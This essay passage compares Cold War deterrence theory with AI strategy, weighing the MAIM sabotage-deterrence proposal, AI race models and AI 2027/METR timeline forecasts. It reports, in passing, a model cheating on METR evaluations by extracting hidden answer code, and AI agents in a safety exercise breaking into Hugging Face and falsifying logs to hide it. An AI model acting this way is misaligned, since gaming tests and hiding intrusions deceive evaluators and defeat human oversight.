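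A judgment can also be tested against later events if someone recorded it beforehand. A British official told Brodie that on the night of Kennedy's speech about the Cuban missiles, the Foreign Office, "to a man", expected the Russians to be in West Berlin the next day. These experienced diplomats had plenty of history to draw on, and they were wrong. Brodie used the story to argue for better judgment, but it also shows that consensus can mislead people who assess foreign governments professionally as badly as it misleads players in a war game.

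Forecasters can be scored for accuracy if they make enough predictions. Suppose two advisers estimate the chance that Moscow will use force in each of 20 crises. One always says 0.1, the other always says 0.4, and Moscow uses force in two. A common measure counts force as 1 and no force as 0, squares the difference between each estimate and the outcome, and averages the squares. The first adviser scores 0.09 and the second 0.18, where lower is better. The method works the same way whether an estimate came from a computer or from a lifetime of reading Clausewitz. But it requires numbers, and Brodie usually wrote "very small" or "surely". One reader might take "very small" to mean 0.1 and another 0.01.

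In 1974 Wohlstetter similarly compared the Pentagon's published forecasts of Soviet missile numbers from the 1960s with the numbers the Soviet Union went on to deploy. He found that the forecasts had usually been too low, though many people had believed that officials always exaggerated the threat. This took only simple counting, but political judgment could not have replaced it.

Other judgments are hard to check because they concern choices that nobody made. Brodie thought it nearly certain that an armed convoy would have reached Berlin in 1948 without a fight. The most startling example in his 1966 book is a footnote, quoted in the *New York Review*, suggesting that "imaginative use of special types of nuclear weapons" earlier in Vietnam might have gone far towards defeating the Viet Cong. The reviewer at first took this for a joke. Brodie could not have proved it, and a reader can only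 ask how well it fits with what he said elsewhere about putting politics first.

Brodie argued that the Soviet leaders never thought they were risking war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that the risks they took were manageable. In 1992 a former Soviet general disclosed that Soviet forces in Cuba had had battlefield nuclear warheads, which American leaders had not known when they were considering an invasion. Brodie may still have been right about Khrushchev's intentions, but he was probably wrong about how dangerous the crisis was because he did not know about this Soviet capability.

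## The proposal to deter a race for superintelligence by threat of sabotage

Brodie misjudged the danger in Cuba partly because he did not know what weapons the Soviet forces there had. A government worried about a rival's AI research has the same difficulty, and some writers who advise governments have again turned to deterrence. They work on AI macrostrategy, the question of which large-scale actions and policies would make the arrival of very capable AI go well. Like the nuclear strategists, they are reasoning about something that has never happened. They ask, for example, whether the United States should try to develop such AI before China does, or whether both countries should agree to wait.

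The closest counterpart to nuclear deterrence theory in AI strategy is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models. The three invoke Herman Kahn in their introduction and describe MAIM as a regime "resembling nuclear mutual assured destruction".

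### What the proposal claims

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They fear that a state with sole access to it could invent weapons that overwhelm every rival, perhaps including a way to disarm nuclear forces. No promise of peaceful use would reassure other states. The state might also lose control of the system, which would endanger its allies as much as its enemies.

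They think the most likely route to such dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and each generation designs a better one. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect a recursion to take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice it and act.

The threatened sabotage would escalate from spying and covert interference to open cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. For the threat to work, each government must be able to see roughly what the other's AI projects are doing, and know that the other is watching and willing to act. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this is feasible because advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground.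 Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A government that expects rivals to wreck its project before completion should then see little point in starting.

Hendrycks and colleagues make two claims that are easily confused. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Oscar Delaney's review of the debate, calls them descriptive and normative MAIM. The descriptive claim is that states will by default threaten sabotage to deter a race for superintelligence. The normative claim is that governments should make this arrangement more stable by explaining their escalation ladders, discussing what they would not tolerate, and developing ways to inspect each other's data centres.

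Hendrycks and Khoja say they are not advocating attacks. They call the nuclear comparison "pedagogical" and hope only to hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states have a more reliable arrangement. They also stress that nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation whereas MAIM depends on preemption, and they compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

This difference reverses the main practical lesson of Wohlstetter and Schelling, who wanted each side's retaliatory force to survive an attack. Under MAIM, each side's most advanced AI projects must remain easy to destroy. Delaney lists policies that would suit a supporter of MAIM, including building data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and deliberately not adopting the highest level of computer security.

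According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Delaney argued in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that sabotage would be a less reliable penalty than nuclear retaliation and that victims might not know who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution, and that nuclear deterrence had worked even when its assumptions were strained. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), however, argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the absence of nuclear war has made governments complacent about a system that is almost certain to fail eventually.

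### When sabotage would pay

A government deciding whether to sabotage a rival's project faces the same kind of calculation as Ellsberg's government deciding whether to strike first. Let *p* be the chance that the project, if left alone, gives the rival a decisive lead, and let the harm from that lead be 100. If sabotage is certain to prevent the lead, it is the better choice when 100*p* is greater than the harm expected from the sabotage itself. That harm might be 10 for a covert cyberattack and 60 for a missile strike that could start a war, so *p* would have to exceed 0.1 for the cyberattack and 0.6 for the strike. If sabotage prevents the lead only half the time, both thresholds double, and the strike is never the better choice because *p* cannot exceed 1.

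| Cost of sabotage | Threshold if sabotage always works | Threshold if it works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 60 | 0.6 | Never pays |

A government that puts *p* at 0.3 should therefore sabotage the project if the cost is 10 and leave it alone if the cost is 40. If the cost is 20, the decision depends on how well sabotage works.

David Abecassis expects the proposal to work badly. He assessed it against conditions for successful deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Developers who discover that someone has corrupted a training run can go back to an earlier saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In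 the war games Abecassis had seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but stopped neither. He admits that the sample is small. The games also have the weakness Brodie found in RAND's, which is that players bring their beliefs with them.

The loss of 100 is just as uncertain. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that states could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, a rival's lead might mean a loss of 30 instead of 100, and sabotage that brings a loss of 40 would never be worthwhile.

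Rapoport's objection that nobody can measure the payoffs holds here, and it weakens this proposal more than it weakened most of the strategists' arguments. Protecting bombers made sense whichever estimate of the payoffs was right, but the decision to wreck a data centre depends on the estimate. The objection matters less for the recommendations about inspection and regular talks, because a government would probably want both whether its threshold for sabotage was 0.1 or 0.6.

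Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, pointed out that a government that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. Suppose dominance is worth 100, a project costs 5, and sabotage destroys the project with probability *s*. Racing is worth 100(1 − *s*) − 5 on average, so the threat deters only if *s* is above 0.95. Abecassis concluded that governments would have to threaten much broader harm than the loss of a project, which would make the regime more dangerous.

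Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat should apply to especially risky methods, such as a recursion, so that a state can keep the rest of its AI programme. This makes deterrence considerably easier. If a state would keep a programme worth 30 by avoiding a recursion but lose it to sabotage by racing, the threat deters once *s* is above 0.65. But both governments would have to know where ordinary AI research ends and a recursion begins.

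### Seeing a rival's project

A nuclear attack is a single event that nobody can miss, but progress towards automated AI research is gradual, and much of it happens inside company offices. Abecassis thought the proposal's main flaw was that it lacked a clear threshold that anyone could monitor. A company that trains a model to write better software will probably also make it better at AI research. Developers cannot predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and they can extend its abilities after training by giving it better tools. A state could therefore approach a recursion in steps too small to justify an attack.

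Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that nations would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. Rendall and colleagues add that AI, unlike aircraft or missiles, is hard to count, and that existing tests of what AI can do are imprecise and often don't measure what they are meant to measure.

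Suppose that one large AI project in ten is really a bid for dominance, and that a foreign intelligence service correctly flags 80 per cent of those but also flags 20 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 100 projects, it flags 8 real bids and 18 harmless projects, so the chance that a flagged project is a real bid is 8/26, or 0.31. If every real bid would succeed and sabotage is sure to work, that chance is high enough to justify sabotage costing 20. A government following the rule would attack harmless projects more than two-thirds of the time.

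Abecassis also found the argument circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that deterrence doesn't need precise thresholds. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on essential services with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test where that threshold lies. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a national blackout would be obvious and could not pass for ordinary business.

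Hendrycks and Khoja add that if talks fail, early acts of sabotage can show that a state has crossed a line. That is true only if the victim realises it has been sabotaged and can guess who did it and why. They are probably right that an anonymous threat can make a project less attractive, but the victim cannot learn from an anonymous attack which research provoked it.

Talks between Washington and Beijing show how far they are from agreeing on a threshold. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the two governments held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023, near San Francisco. At a follow-up meeting in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese delegates treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and turned the discussion to American export controls. That November, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of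 nuclear command and control. The Trump administration then showed little interest until the spring of 2026, when Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, alarmed both governments.

After Trump and Xi met in late September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the new dialogue had begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. But on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

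In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Earlier in the year, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, and had falsified logs to try to hide it. If agents like these got into a Chinese data centre, Beijing would have to decide whether it was an accident or the first step in an American escalation. A warning channel could help Beijing decide, but what officials have announced about it doesn't cover what kind of research would provoke sabotage.

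### Companies and governments

Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM requires "rational actors" to control the most dangerous AI. Philip Green doubted that governments were rational in the way deterrence requires, and with AI it is not even clear that governments make the decisions. Governments owned the missiles in the Cold War, but American companies own most of the data centres that MAIM would put at risk.

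Delaney treats each country as a single decision-maker and admits the assumption fits China better than the United States. He expects the US government to take more control if China starts attacking. Abecassis fears officials may instead let companies race, because any interference might ruin the country's chance of winning.

Sabotage is also less effective when several companies are competing. Suppose that three American firms each have an independent 0.3 chance of achieving a decisive lead. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. If China destroys one firm's project, the chance falls only to 0.51. To change the result much, China would have to attack all three or persuade Washington to restrain them.

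Green also insisted that leaders must see a situation much as the analyst does. Hendrycks and Khoja say we should assume Chinese analysts are as alert to the strategic importance of AI as American ones. The Swiss meeting suggests this was not true in 2024, though the shared alarm over Mythos two years later supports it. Rendall and colleagues still think many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That would make them less likely to attack or to believe a threat of attack.

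So the objection holds against treating the United States as a single decision-maker, but it is weaker against the assumption of rationality. As Abecassis points out, deterrence requires only that leaders respond to the threat of losses, not that they be perfectly rational. And rational leaders would not guarantee peace. Hendrycks and Khoja write that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and do not cooperate.

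### Choosing a game for the race

Rapoport and Green complained that Cold War analysts picked the game before looking at the evidence, and the same complaint can be made about formal models of AI races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models an agreed halt to superintelligence research, describes a disagreement in earlier work over which game fits the race. Some modellers had treated it as a prisoner's dilemma. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued that it was a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather both held back than race alone, and races only because it fears the other will.

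One unknown number can decide whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In the earlier arms race, holding back together is worth 3 to each side and racing alone is worth 5. Suppose any race also carries a chance *c* of losing control of the AI, an outcome worth 0 to everyone. Racing alone is then worth 5(1 − *c*), which is more than 3 only when *c* is below 0.4. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma when *c* is 0.2, but at 0.6 it is a trust dilemma, in which each government needs only to be convinced that the other will hold back. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that AI's pursuit of power poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Lisa Abraham and colleagues at RAND have since put both games into one model, which is a better response than choosing between them.

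*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is one of the earliest models of this kind. Each team has some ability and decides how much speed to give up for safety. The fastest team wins, and its safety level, from 0 to 1, is its chance of avoiding disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The variable *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

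Suppose two teams know each other's ability, and the leader is ahead by 0.3 on a scale where a team gains 1 by abandoning all safety. If *e* is 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the other team can overtake it by choosing just under 0.5. Overtaking gives that team a payoff of nearly 0.5, compared with 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for letting the leader win. The other team prefers to overtake whenever the leader's safety level is above the lead divided by *e*, which here is 0.6. If *e* is 1, so that losing is as bad as disaster, that threshold falls to 0.3.

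In the model, danger can increase when teams know more about each other's abilities. This is awkward for MAIM, whose supporters want more transparency. But the model contains no sabotage and no agreements, so a team that sees a rival catching up can respond only by cutting corners on safety. Inspectors who could enforce a limit on both teams would change the teams' incentives.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the AI race with the nuclear standoff. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage if it does not, *I* the cost of acting and *V* the prize. Striking pays only when *V* is greater than

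(*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π

With *I* at 10, *D* at 1,000 and π at 0.5, the prize must be worth more than 1,020. Retaliation deters because a more destructive war raises the value the prize must have. In the AI race, π becomes the chance that the winner keeps control of its system. If it loses control, the state that held back suffers the same ruin, so *D* applies equally to racing and waiting and drops out of the comparison. If the loser of a safe race is left with nothing, racing is then the better choice whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π, or 20. For any prize between 20 and 1,020, each state has reason to race even though the expected result is worse than if no state had raced.

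This explains why someone might want sabotage as a substitute for the missing second strike. But the result depends on the assumption that the winner dominates the loser in every field, which Fearon disputes. A forum post, *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, argues that MAIM is a poor analogy with nuclear deterrence because it never settles into a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only their own choice. That claim also depends on assumptions, because nobody can show it without first assigning payoffs.

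The objection therefore applies to the formal models. It applies less to Hendrycks and colleagues, whose argument does not depend on a particular payoff matrix but does require rivals who are tempted to race. Rendall and colleagues find it far from clear that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chip sales to China. If they are right, public preparations for sabotage might help create the race those preparations are meant to prevent.

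### Threats that change the targets

Green faulted Kahn for studying the effects of a nuclear war one at a time. The equivalent question for MAIM is what states will do once they believe the threat, and one obvious response is to protect their data centres. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum warned in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only missile strikes would remain as a threat, a situation they called dangerously unstable. In the earlier table, the options with small losses would disappear, and a government would have to choose between a strike with a loss of 60 and doing nothing.

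Hendrycks and Khoja foresee this and want states to avoid protective measures that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. They also argue that a state that hardens its projects anyway will use up resources and reveal its intentions. But a state can have good reasons for hardening that are unrelated to dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves fear that criminals and terrorists will obtain dangerous AI, and a company that secures its models against thieves also makes covert sabotage harder for a foreign government.

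Rendall and colleagues also think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips, more likely to become a war. Delaney thinks that once such a war had begun, attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war in peacetime over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research, though they note that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba.

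Delaney's own estimate also illustrates the problem. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 per cent chance that it will then delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will then back down. Because each estimate is conditional on the ones before it, they can be multiplied, which gives about 25 per cent for the descriptive claim. But the result would be 15 per cent if all three estimates were ten points too high, and 39 per cent if all three were ten points too low.

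The product also omits the case in which deterrence works best, where Washington expects attacks and never races, so China has no reason to attack. Delaney acknowledges that the three premises together affect whether the United States races at all, but the 25 per cent figure does not include that possibility. The omission of interactions is the most damaging objection to MAIM, because a successful threat changes what the other side builds, how it protects what it builds and how much it hides.

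### Self-defence or aggression

Green complained that the strategists had put their political preferences into their premises. Hendrycks and colleagues define MAIM as the response to an "aggressive bid" for dominance, so the definition already puts the state making the bid at fault. When Rehman and colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression" and that seeking total dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war.

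That position is defensible, but the facts about AI do not require it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another writer on AI strategy, also expects superintelligence to give its owner enormous power. As Rendall and colleagues describe his 2024 argument, he wanted the United States to race ahead and use part of its lead to make the technology safe. He and Hendrycks agree about much of the technology but disagree mainly about whether an American lead would be a safeguard or a provocation, so Aschenbrenner would call the same Chinese attack on an American data centre aggression.

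The critics have preferences as well. Abecassis concludes that governments should draw the line much earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, and should prevent advanced AI altogether. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, made a similar proposal in 2023 for an international moratorium, enforced by airstrike if necessary. Abecassis's objections to monitoring a recursion are good, but a reader who wants advanced AI soon would not draw the same conclusion from them.

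The objection holds, but it is less serious than it was for the strategists Green attacked, because these writers mostly make their preferences clear. Delaney goes furthest, and does what Enthoven had asked of systems analysts. He gives one list of policies for readers who prefer MAIM to an American race, and another for those who prefer the race. He says the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe with or without extra time, and how good a future shared with China would be compared with one that the United States dominated.

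## Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research

A government that relied on MAIM would have to judge how soon a rival's project could hand AI research over to AI systems. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, publishes the most explicit calculations of that date. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding, speeds up AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. In a note added that November, Kokotajlo and his colleagues explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. A median date has an even chance of being too early, and it falls after the most likely year when something might take decades longer than expected but can't happen much sooner.

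### From timed tasks to a date

The forecast starts from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the first set ranged from one-second software steps to research problems on which experts make progress in eight hours. That range let METR put six years of models on one graph, where the horizon kept doubling. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* calls a nice straight line "a great place for a forecast to start".

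The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, extended the line to a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The calculation needs several inputs:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Time horizon of the best current model | Measured on METR's tasks |
| Time the horizon takes to double | Extrapolated from past models |
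| Whether later doublings come faster | Judged |
| Horizon that a superhuman coder needs | Judged |
| Extra time to make the coder fast and cheap | Judged |
| How much AI speeds up AI research along the way | Judged |

Each forecaster gave a range for the uncertain inputs. A program drew a value from every range, calculated the resulting date, and repeated this many times to show how often each date came up.

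A second method, "benchmarks and gaps", started from the date when AI would reach its best possible score on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, and added the time needed to close each remaining gap between the test and real work. *Comments on AI 2027* objected that people are poor at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they keep discovering new gaps after AI has closed the old ones. The forecasters also adjusted the results by hand, mainly because governments might intervene and companies might stumble or have other priorities. For three sets of forecasts, *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* lists median dates of 2028, 2027 and 2032 before adjustment, and 2030, 2028 and 2033 after.

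### How far the inputs move the date

Anyone can redo the core of this calculation by hand, which was never possible with Kahn's estimate of economic recovery. In May 2026, METR put the time horizon of the best model it had tested at 16 hours or more. A task that takes a person a working year is about 2,000 hours, roughly seven doublings from 16 hours. METR's published doubling times were 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days for models since 2023, and 196 days for the whole record since 2019.

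| Doubling time | One year of work | Three years of work | One year of work, if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2028 | June 2028 | August 2027 |
| 131 days | November 2028 | June 2029 | March 2028 |
| 196 days | February 2030 | December 2030 | February 2029 |

The dates differ by more than three years, although all are based on the same measurement. Requiring three years of work instead of one adds 1.6 doublings, or five to ten months. An error of a factor of two in the starting horizon moves the date by only one doubling time.

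Even so, the starting figure was doubtful. METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

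METR has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow from 40 hours to one year of work around July 2028 and three years around January 2029. Both dates fall well inside the table's range, so the new measurements haven't changed the overall forecast much.

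The choice of tasks matters more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random inside AI companies. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, which take more than a year at 89 days each. METR's new tests also included work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed useful, and that the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

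*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, compares the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly than AI 2027 or METR's trend implied. Naam has little data from Anthropic, which he says has published less, so he can't show that the same is true there. But choosing a research direction is much more like the messy work in his data than like writing a program that either passes its tests or doesn't.

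The objection to made-up inputs therefore holds against any forecast of a particular year. It is weaker against the claim that governments should prepare for automated AI research soon, because even the slowest projection in the table gives a date before 2031. Supporters of that claim still have to show that success on timed tasks carries over to research, and METR's own tests of judgment give a reason to doubt that it does.

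### What titotal found in the model

In June 2025, a pseudonymous computational physicist examined the models' assumptions and code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025). titotal's main objection was to the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite on the same date whether it starts at one minute or one day. By titotal's count, the whole model was only about 300 lines of code.

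It may be reasonable to expect some acceleration, because someone who can run a two-year project can probably run a four-year one, so later doublings may require fewer new skills. But that is no reason to choose 10 per cent over 5 per cent, and the choice had a large effect on the result.

The forecasters replied in detail and admitted that a graph they had shared on social media did not represent the model's typical path to a superhuman coder in 2027. They dropped one argument for acceleration and accepted that RE-Bench might not belong in the second method. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, had already released a revised model that moved his dates somewhat later, though titotal thought most of the objections still applied to it. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that relying on the time horizon had "huge weaknesses". Nobody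 knew which horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite one would. They added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on companies' revenue, and each author chose their own weights for the three.

Other writers thought titotal had asked too much. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the substance but argued that titotal demanded a very close match to past data even where it mattered little. *The practical value of flawed models* called the critique phenomenal but defended using imperfect models. Its author had earlier tried the forecasters' code and set the chance of accelerating growth to about zero because the assumption looked suspicious.

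Critics replied that a poor model is not always better than none, citing the American economist Paul Samuelson, whose textbook for years included a graph forecasting that Soviet output would overtake America's. His readers would probably have done better without it. The AI Futures model at least lets sceptical readers change an assumption and see the effect, as one blogger did.

### Predictions that someone can score

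In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the 2025 predictions in their AI 2027 scenario and concluded that the forecast quantities were moving at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to 75 per cent with data up to July 2026, and to between 70 and 90 per cent in the August update. At 65 per cent, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

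Kahn could never score his table of postwar states this way, and Brodie's verbal judgments were hard to score too. But the single percentage covers predictions that fared very differently. The forecasters estimated that AI was speeding up research by only 17 per cent of the amount they had predicted, while data-centre construction and benchmark scores were closer to schedule. The companies' revenue later passed the prediction. A reader who thinks the speed-up of research matters most would have graded the scenario much lower at the time of that estimate than the forecasters did.

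In 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Nardo's *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026) reviewed claim by claim. Most of the technical predictions held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves and the size of the largest training run in 2024. The political and cultural ones mostly failed. This is good evidence that Kokotajlo understands technical trends, but weaker support for a forecast whose timing will depend partly on regulators, wars and stock markets.

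The group's dates have also moved a great deal. The Japanese editor Isshiki, who had thought the original forecast close to fortune-telling, reported in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026) that a new model in December 2025 had central dates of May 2031 for an AI that could automate coding and July 2034 for superintelligence. Kokotajlo's own median for automated coding was late 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at mid-2028 by April 2026. He had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and the horizon he thought necessary from three years of work to one.

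In a simple extrapolation from 16 hours, those two changes bring the date forward by about 17 months, close to the amount he moved it. The lower requirement accounts for seven to nine of those months. New measurements supported the faster doubling, but the requirement was a matter of judgment, and a reader who sees only the new median can't tell how much each change contributed.

### Inside Anthropic

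The largest revision followed a report that METR published on 5 November 2026. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thought the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

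Employees who used the best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive with it as without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered quick polls on the company's chat system and because speeding up an employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists other limits that METR acknowledged. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025, the basis for comparison, may also have been unusually slow.

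Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, co-founder Sam McCandlish explains that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. That is a sensible reason, as were the Air Force's reasons for keeping the bomber-base study secret, but outsiders have to trust the people who saw the data, much as Blackett did.

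The missing-data objection has changed since the 1960s. Nobody had records of recovery from a nuclear war, whereas records of AI research exist but are privately held. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR depends on the companies for access, which led some critics to question whether it can check Anthropic. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's June post on GPT-5.6 Sol. This limits what METR can publish, though it doesn't show that the findings are wrong. METR reached a conclusion that was awkward for a company that was about to go public and whose chief executive had just called for slower progress.

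### The November forecast

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed the work. They meant, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They put the chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

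They began by converting METR's figures into a single number. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal, and 80 per cent of that is about 0.7, so AI had raised the pace to 1.7 times its old level. The same arithmetic gives 1.24 for METR's lowest plausible pace and 2.6 for its highest. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that the well-known forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so the low end of METR's range would have surprised him very little.

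Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to find when a superhuman researcher would arrive:

| Method | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's skill at choosing research | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on a general capability index | July or December 2027 |
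| Keep only those runs of their existing model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but this is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems, because most of the methods use Anthropic's own data or METR's reading of it. A single error there would move several dates at once.

The last method keeps only the runs that match the observed pace, so it keeps the old model and relies on its least likely outcomes. In August, the most aggressive version of the model gave a pace of 1.7 by November a chance of less than 4 per cent. Someone who had been 90 per cent sure of the model, and had given the other 10 per cent to a rival theory on which such a pace had a 30 per cent chance, should now be about 45 per cent sure of the rival. The forecasters knew the model had gone wrong and examined several possible explanations without settling on one. They published the new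 dates quickly because they thought the matter urgent.

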